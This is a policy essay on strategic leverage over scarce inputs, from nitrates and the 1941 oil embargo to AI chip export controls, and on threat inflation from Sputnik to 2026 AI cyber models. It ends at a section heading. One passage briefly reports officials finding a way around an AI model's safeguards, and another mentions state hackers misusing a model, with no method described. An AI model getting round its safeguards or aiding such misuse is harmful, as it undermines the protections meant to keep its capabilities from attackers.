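A leading state can also try to stay ahead by cutting off something its rivals need to catch up. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman defined a country's dependence as the part of its well-being that its trading partners have the power to take away. Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic explains why private firms let that dependence grow. Supplying governments have to judge how much they can gain from a cut-off and for how long.

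### How a cut-off works and wears off

A state gains leverage from an essential input with no good substitute if it controls the suppliers or can persuade them to stop selling. A state that does not produce the input can still have leverage if it controls a sea route, or a machine that every producer uses.

The target usually has some of the input in store and keeps part of its supply, which gives it time to respond:

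months of supply = stockpile / (monthly use − monthly supply that continues)

Suppose a country uses 100 units a month, produces 20 and has 480 stockpiled. If an embargo ends its imports, it falls 80 units short each month and the stockpile runs out after six months. If it cuts its use to 80 and smugglers bring in 20, the monthly shortfall is only 40 and the stockpile lasts a year. A new factory that takes ten months to build would open in time only in the second case.

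Using the leverage also tends to weaken it. When a supplier cuts off an input, the price rises, which rewards smugglers and new producers, and other customers learn not to rely on that supplier.

### Nitrates and naval oil

Armies in 1914 needed nitrates to make explosives, and Chile supplied almost 80 per cent of the world's total, according to *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. Chile was neutral and would have kept selling to Germany. Britain could stop the trade because its navy controlled the Atlantic.

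Germany had planned for a short war and had enough nitrate for roughly six months. It gained a little time by seizing stocks at the port of Antwerp. In 1913, the chemical company BASF had opened the first factory to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, but it was meant for fertiliser. By May 1915 BASF was turning ammonia into nitrates on a large scale, and in 1917 it opened a much bigger plant at Leuna. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might have lost the war much earlier without synthetic nitrogen.

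The blockade still hurt Germany. Explosives had priority for nitrogen, so farmers got far less fertiliser and harvests fell. Chile also suffered, although it had not imposed the blockade. Synthetic nitrogen spread after the war, and by the 1930s Chile supplied only a small fraction of the world's nitrogen.

Britain chose to make its navy dependent on imported fuel. As head of the Royal Navy from 1911, Winston Churchill had to decide whether its new battleships should burn coal, which Britain had plenty of, or oil, which came from distant countries. Oil-fired ships were faster, went further on a load of fuel and needed fewer stokers. The first oil-fired battleships had a design speed of 25 knots, compared with 21 for most of the fleet. Churchill chose oil, and in 1914 the government paid about £2 million for a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company.

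The risk proved real in 1917, when German submarines sank so many tankers that the British navy ordered its ships to steam more slowly to save fuel. Britain got through the shortage largely because the United States, by far the biggest oil producer, was on its side.

### The oil embargo of 1941

By 1941 Japan depended on the United States for about 80 per cent of its oil. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. American officials then declined to release money for oil purchases, and deliveries stopped. Some historians doubt that Roosevelt intended a complete embargo.

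Japan had about 43 million barrels in store when it went to war that December. It used about 26 million barrels in the following year and could produce about 3 million at home, so without new supplies its stock would have lasted

43 / (26 − 3) ≈ 1.9 years.

The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where it had been fighting since 1937. Japan's leaders refused, and they thought waiting would make their position worse. Their planners expected the Japanese fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's size to about 30 per cent by 1944, as new American ships entered service. The Dutch East Indies produced more than twice as much oil as Japan needed, and Japan could reach them by sea. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months after the oil stopped, partly to keep the American fleet away while it seized the Indies.

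Roosevelt had foreseen this. Days before the freeze, he said publicly that if the United States had cut off Japan's oil a year earlier, Japan would probably have attacked the Dutch East Indies and there would have been a war.

Japan already had its ambitions, and the oil embargo set a deadline for pursuing them. The embargo failed as a threat, but denying Japan oil was very effective in the war that followed. Although Japan captured the oilfields, American submarines and aircraft sank its tankers, and by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan. A state that uses a cut-off to change a rival's policy therefore has to consider whether the rival can seize a replacement, and whether it would rather fight than concede.

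### From lithography machine to data centre

AI chips come from a supply chain with several points at which one or a few companies dominate.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | United States |
| Logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
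| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Large data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes them. A chipmaker then cuts the wafer into dies, the small pieces of silicon that do the calculations. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic dies at about 90 per cent.

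The logic dies also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data and is made by stacking memory dies. In the packaging stage, TSMC joins logic and memory through thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory. Companies then install the finished chips in servers and connect tens of thousands of them to train a frontier model.

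The United States has leverage over foreign companies partly because they use American technology, and it claims the right under its own law to regulate some foreign products made with that technology. But it does not control the whole chip supply chain, so it also needs allies. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict their own exports of chipmaking machines.

### Who has the compute

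Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the United States had received 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, reports that the American share of new compute rose from just over 60 per cent a year in 2022–24 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, so the average chip there was at most about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Segal's figure of 15 per cent for China in May 2025 came from a count of computer clusters, so comparing it with Epoch's estimate does not show a decline.

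Location is only a rough guide to who can use the chips, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include rented and smuggled chips, and estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world total at 17.1 million, which would give China about 16 per cent. ChinaTalk is confident of its estimate only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much they rent abroad.

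### American export controls, 2022 to 2026

The US controls, which began in October 2022, aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau tightened the rules in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

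The United States then both tightened and loosened its export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In April the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it lifted that restriction. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that in December the administration announced Nvidia could sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for sale there.

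The rule carrying out this decision, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, limited shipments of each product to China to half the number sold for use in the United States and required an outside laboratory to test every shipment. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to one million chips. Those chips would have provided more computing power than Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was likely to produce in all of 2026. But the sales stalled, partly because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

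The next major change concerned rented computing power. The bureau had previously advised that export law did not cover it, because it was a service and the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a rule in November 2026 made a significant exception. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. That limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling.

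National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule counts data centres together if they share work. A Chinese developer therefore cannot get around it by splitting one large training run across several sites. It may still be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would help it serve customers but not train a frontier model. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already had such developers as customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

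### China's rare earths

China also has leverage, through its control of rare earths. These are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small quantities, above all in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after the United States sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. In May, Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

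The shortages soon affected American chip policy. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart rare earth shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Under a truce the two governments agreed in October 2025, the United States paused some technology restrictions for a year in return for renewed access to rare earths, according to The Business Times' *China earns US$500 million per hour from exports supercharged by AI*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule extending its controls to the affiliates of blacklisted companies.

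China's restrictions on rare earths take effect faster than American restrictions on chips, because factories keep only small stocks of magnets, while a data centre can go on using its chips for years. But China's restrictions should also be easier to escape. In 2010, when China mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths, it restricted sales to Japan during a dispute. Prices soared, Japan financed an Australian producer, and by 2018 China's share of mining had fallen to about 70 per cent. Refining has been slower to move out of China, which is why its restrictions still worked in 2025. But a rare-earth refinery is much easier to build than an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML has managed to produce commercially.

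### What China makes and what it smuggles

The best evidence that the chip controls work is how little computing power China's own industry produces. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The main constraint on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory.

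Huawei has got around the shortage in all the ways one would expect.

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Foreign memory stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled memory | 80,000 |

Half of these chips use a substitute for high-bandwidth memory, about a third use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and only 16 per cent use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

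Investor.bg's *Китай получава по 500 млн. долара на час от износ* gives a much brighter picture for China. It cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from 10 to 41 per cent in five years, and its forecast that this will reach 86 per cent by 2030. Both accounts could be right, because self-sufficiency also rises when imports fall. For example, a country that uses 100 chips and makes 10 of them is 10 per cent self-sufficient. If its imports fall from 90 to 30 and its output doubles to 20, it becomes 40 per cent self-sufficient but has half as many chips to use.

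Smugglers have evaded chip export controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

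Even leaky export controls raise costs. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company that relied on them might get only half as many chips for its money.

### Slower models

In late November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that two leading Chinese developers faced delays. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had not released GLM-5.5 on schedule. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Its next flagship could slip to mid-2027.

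These reports come from unnamed sources, and the renting rule was only a week old, so Moonshot's delay was still a forecast. Z.ai was also delayed because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation mostly slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing power affect the big training runs behind new ones.

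Kimi K3 is the main evidence on the other side. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers had too little compute to reach the frontier. Within days Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, released a model close to the best American ones, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Scarcity may have forced Moonshot to use its chips more efficiently. But Moonshot also rents much of its computing power, preferably overseas. Its success may therefore reflect a gap in the controls, which the November rule is supposed to close, rather than an ability to do without many advanced chips.

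The shortage has hit Chinese companies harder when they run models than when they train them. Liu (2026), in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers two days after the launch because it could not meet demand. The controls have also encouraged Chinese developers to release powerful open-weight models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* pointed out in 2025 that a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips can let an American hosting company run its model instead.

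But the argument that scarcity helps China goes too far. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell the chips they have. China did restrict imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in 2025, but apparently to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, whose customers might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

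The evidence suggests that the controls have denied China much computing power and delayed it somewhat, but that its developers are no more than several months behind the frontier. The next test is whether they can train large models on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out.

### What the supplier loses

Ding and Dafoe warned in 2021 that using leverage can shift market share to foreign competitors. Their example was chipmaking equipment, where American firms held about half the world market. Suppose American firms sell 50 units a year, 15 of them to China, and foreign firms also sell 50. If Washington alone bans sales to China and foreign firms fill the gap, China still gets its equipment, while American sales fall to 35 and foreign sales rise to 65. If every firm spends 15 per cent of its revenue on research, American research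 spending falls by 30 per cent and foreign research spending rises by 30 per cent. The Dutch and Japanese restrictions of 2023 reduced this problem for the most advanced machines, but Chinese toolmakers can still gain customers.

The losses on chips are easier to see. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban in April 2025. Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and said it would lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

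IFP argues that denying chips to China does not give Huawei the market, because Huawei cannot make enough of them and Beijing would favour Chinese suppliers anyway. The worldwide chip shortage also limits Nvidia's losses, since it can sell other buyers much of what it cannot sell to China. That protection would disappear if the shortage ended or Huawei solved its memory problem, and the sales Nvidia lost would then fund a stronger competitor.

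### How far chips resemble oil

Russell and McGravey consider oil a better guide to AI than nuclear technology, and the comparison works well for leverage. IAPS points out that compute, like oil, is scarce, useful for both war and business, and controlled by few actors. More compute is nearly always better, which is not true of nuclear weapons. Production of advanced chips is even more concentrated than oil production was. The United States produced a little over 60 per cent of the world's oil in 1940, well below TSMC's share of the most advanced logic dies.

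A conqueror would find chip factories harder to use than oilfields. During the Second World War, Japan got captured oilfields producing again within months. TSMC's factories depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, and would probably stop working soon after an invasion of Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply. Replacing the chips it cannot buy is therefore a poor reason for China to attack Taiwan, though it may have others.

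Oil importers protect themselves with reserves, but reserves work less well for chips because chips and their parts go out of date. Most of the foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled did not fit its newest chip, so it had to put the memory into an older model.

Chips differ from oil mainly in that they keep working after the supplier stops selling. Denying a country chips therefore reduces its share of the world's compute without shutting down what it already has. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. If a country with 10 per cent of the total got no more chips while that growth continued, its share would fall to about 3 per cent after one year and below 1 per cent after two. That would be a severe loss, but its government would not face a date on which its data centres stopped running, as Japan's government did with its ships.

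## How governments come to believe a technology is decisive

Japan's leaders in 1941 could calculate roughly when their oil would run out. Governments can seldom make such a calculation about a new technology. They have to decide how much to spend on it years before anyone knows what it will do, and they can come to think it decisive for reasons that have little to do with its effects.

### Why belief runs ahead of evidence

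Uncertainty about whether a technology will be decisive can be enough to justify a large programme. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that a technology will be decisive. If it is, falling behind would cost the country 1,000, and a programme costing 50 would prevent that. The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is more than the programme costs, so the programme is worth funding even though the technology probably won't be decisive. Ministers are unlikely to mention those odds when they ask parliament for the money, so they tend to express more confidence in public than the decision required.

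The calculation also leaves out the rival's response. If the rival starts its own programme, each country may have spent 50 without gaining on the other. Officials still have a personal reason to err on the side of spending, because voters remember a government that missed a real threat but don't notice money in the defence budget that was spent on an imaginary one.

Governments also treat a rival's spending as evidence. Suppose an analyst gives a technology a 20 per cent chance of being decisive, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a rival is three times as likely to start a big programme if the technology is decisive as if it is not. News of such a programme raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. This reasoning is sound if the rival has evidence of its own, but if the rival was only copying the analyst's government, the analyst has learned nothing about the technology.

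Governments can come to take a technology seriously because they think a rival does, and telepathy is an absurd example. In 1960 a French magazine reported that the US Navy had tested telepathy aboard a submarine. The story was almost certainly false, but the Soviet physiologist Leonid Vasiliev used it to argue for state-funded research. American intelligence agencies later noticed the Soviet work and funded their own psychic research from 1972 to 1995.

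States want some technologies because they bring prestige, which Gilpin defined as a reputation for power. This reputation is useful because other states may give way to a country they believe to be strong. The political scientist Lilach Gilady, in *The Price of Prestige* (2018), compares some government projects to luxury goods, which people buy partly because everyone can see what they cost. The American moon landings cost about $25 billion. In a meeting recorded in November 1962, President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that only the contest with the Soviet Union justified the expense. But rank is relative, so two states that spend equally on prestige may both keep the rank they had.

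An alarm can also succeed politically whether or not it is true. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, uses the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Someone with authority says that the survival of the country, or of something else people value, is at stake. If the audience accepts this, the government can do things that normal politics would not allow, such as spending in secret or skipping the usual procedures. The theory deliberately leaves out whether the threat is real, so it can explain why an alarm worked but cannot be used to judge whether it should have.

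People who warn that a technology is decisive often gain from the warning. An armed service may get a bigger budget, and a company may get contracts or publicity. Such incentives probably helped to lengthen the American lists of critical technologies during the rivalry with Japan. They are a reason to check the claims rather than dismiss them, because the people who know most about a weapon usually work for an organisation that makes or operates it.

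### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket as the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) it had tested that August. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour, and nobody had a defence against it. President Eisenhower said publicly that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but few politicians or journalists shared his calm.

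In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev encouraged this belief in February 1959 by announcing that his country had organised mass production of the missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the agencies' February 1960 estimate with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

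| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts had seen the Soviet Union keep testing its first ICBM and assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. But the missile was huge, and its very cold liquid fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better model.

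There were signs of this at the time. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 further test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August it had counted only 15. In April 1960 another group finished checking about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

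The CIA began to suspect that the Soviet missile programme was small, while the Air Force concluded that American intelligence was failing to find a large one. That was possible, since spy planes had not covered much of the country, but it meant that failing to find missiles could never count against the Air Force's view. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) records that in September 1961 the Air Force still believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers. The Air Force based this partly on Khrushchev's bluffing, arguing that Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country without a substantial missile force.

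The estimates also matched each service's interests. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* shows that by August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that they set out three possible Soviet missile programmes. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in reply, expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The director of the CIA expected 400. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 200, which was still more than twice the true number. Their estimate was the closest, but perhaps only because a low figure suited their interests.

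Senators including Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy, who were both preparing to run for president, sided with the Air Force. At a hostile hearing in January 1960, Johnson's committees demanded to know why the government had changed its "yardstick". A year earlier, the defence secretary had testified that the Soviet Union *could* soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, but officials now talked about what it probably intended to build. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and narrowly won. A paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to the impression that the Soviet surge in rocketry made on analysts, legislators and the public.

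The dispute over the missile gap led the CIA to send a U-2 spy plane to photograph suspected missile sites on 1 May 1960. The Soviet Union shot it down, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. That August an American satellite brought back the first usable photographs of Soviet territory from space. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. In September the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The same document puts the number of medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Western Europe, so America's allies had good reason to be afraid. The United States had more than 50 ICBMs by the end of the year, which meant the gap was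 in its favour.

### What the alarm paid for

Some of the money spent after Sputnik did a lot of good. Congress created NASA in 1958 and voted about $1 billion for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, rose from $40 million to $134 million in a year. The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later financed the forerunner of the internet. The satellite that helped to end the scare was part of a programme that Eisenhower had approved in early 1958.

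Much of the spending on missiles was wasteful. The United States sent medium-range missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey to make up for its supposed weakness. They stood above ground, where a Soviet attack could easily destroy them, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove the ones in Turkey to help settle the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Air Force put its Titan I missile into service in 1962 and retired it by 1965.

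The Kennedy administration kept building missiles after it learned the truth about the Soviet arsenal, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union had begun its own build-up and had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War. In the Air Force's defence, many of the new missiles were in hardened silos or on submarines, which made American retaliation more certain than with bombers on open airfields.

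The best spending, such as that on better schools and reconnaissance satellites, would have been worthwhile whether the Soviet Union had 4 missiles or 400. Eisenhower seems to have understood this. When a committee he had appointed recommended spending more than $20 billion on fallout shelters, he largely ignored the recommendation. The whole defence budget was then about $40 billion a year.

### What governments have said about AI

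China's cabinet published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and noted that other developed countries were already treating it as a way to strengthen themselves. The White House had issued reports on AI the previous autumn, and an AI from Google DeepMind had beaten the best human players at the board game Go. The plan set targets for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Chinese officials said in December 2026 that the industry had already passed 1.2 trillion yuan, though the total depends heavily on what they count as part of it.

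In September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* still uses the line to show how leaders see AI. Putin also said that it would be undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly on AI, and that Russia would share what it learned. Russia did not publish a national AI strategy until 2019 and has not become a leading developer. The remark is weak evidence of what the Russian government believed, because the government did so little to act on it.

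The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI, which delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission said that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that it took seriously China's ambition to become the world leader in AI within a decade. The American report thus cited a Chinese plan that had pointed to American activity. Either government could still have been right, but neither could treat the other's plan as wholly independent evidence that AI was decisive.

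Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which stood to gain from public spending on AI. The members also knew the subject far better than most of Congress. The commission recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implied $16 billion in 2025. Segal puts the 2025 figure at about $3.3 billion. Washington adopted much of the commission's language but provided only about a fifth of the recommended funding for that year, although private companies invested so much that more public money may have seemed unnecessary.

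The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 compared AI to the space race. It argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. By September 2026, President Trump was making the argument more briefly. Mint quotes him as saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI, wins." He did not define winning in that remark or explain how AI might affect power, a subject the commission had covered in more than 700 pages.

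Chinese leaders also call AI strategic, but they emphasise different benefits. In 2018 Xi Jinping compared AI to the lead goose in a flock, with other technologies following it. In April 2025 he called for self-reliance and for AI that is useful in practice, while warning of unprecedented risks. According to Mint, Beijing treats AI mainly as part of an economic transformation, even though Chinese economists doubt that it will create enough jobs. Business Today contrasts Trump's wish to stay ahead and not slow down with Xi's insistence that AI stay "under human control".

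Some of this difference comes from their positions, since the country that is ahead has reason to speak of a race it is winning, and the one behind has reason to ask for cooperation and limits. China's armed forces also expect AI to transform warfare, as the government's 2019 defence white paper said. But China's policy on chips suggests that the difference is partly one of belief. A government that thought the next two years would decide the competition would have bought every Nvidia chip it could get. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips makes more sense if it expects a long competition in which dependence on foreign chips is the greater danger.

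A government can also think AI is decisive without thinking it is dangerous. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that in September Trump called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president. The United States has usually justified exceptional measures by citing the threat of China's progress, and only occasionally the threat of the technology itself.

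### Claude Mythos Preview

That began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the big banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted the banks to prepare for Mythos and later models like it. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and said many of the bankers were already in Washington that day.

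Governments routinely warn banks about hackers, but the US government took an exceptional step in June when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that the commerce secretary explained the order in a letter, writing that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) adds that officials acted after discovering a way around Fable 5's safeguards, days after its release. Just Security contrasts the order with the administration's earlier "hands off" approach to export restrictions.

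The fear was reasonable, because Chinese state hackers had already used an Anthropic model in 2025. But the government's position was hard to follow. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as too dangerous for government use, while the Commerce Department now considered the company's models too dangerous for foreigners. The government also withdrew the order quickly, which suggests that officials had not decided how serious the danger was.

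Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. As a competitor, Altman had a motive to make that accusation. In September OpenAI said its own Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, and it limited the most powerful features to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to reassure governments about risk while persuading investors that business was good. Chinese firms have exaggerated too. Qihoo 360, a security company, described its own AI as a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to Defense.info's *AI Is a National Security Problem*.

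The marketing explanation is incomplete, however. A frightening model may impress customers, but in June Anthropic lost all its sales of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of that fear, until the government relented. A company that exaggerates a danger to attract attention cannot control what officials do once they believe it.

### The cryptography findings

Encryption protects bank payments and military messages. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve some of them. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum standards, that are based on different mathematics.

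AI produced its first striking result in cryptanalysis in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and had improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

Two further findings became public within a week, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run, though the company had no practical way to break them.

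The other finding concerned encryption already in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a statement with two other US bodies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately.

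The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research or confine it to small teams working closely with the agency. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, this request followed the undisclosed discovery, not the theoretical attack. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid.

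On 5 December the two companies confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, they said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

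That argument is stronger than it sounds, because two companies had just made such discoveries independently. Suppose four other organisations each have a 30 per cent chance of finding the same weakness within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 per cent. A pause at Anthropic and OpenAI would not lower that chance, though it could still prevent the companies from finding further weaknesses, whose details a spy might steal before anyone fixed them.

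The week also showed how quickly an alarm can spread beyond the control of the people who raise it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption. Cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared. By Saturday an American official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

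### Sound inference or threat inflation?

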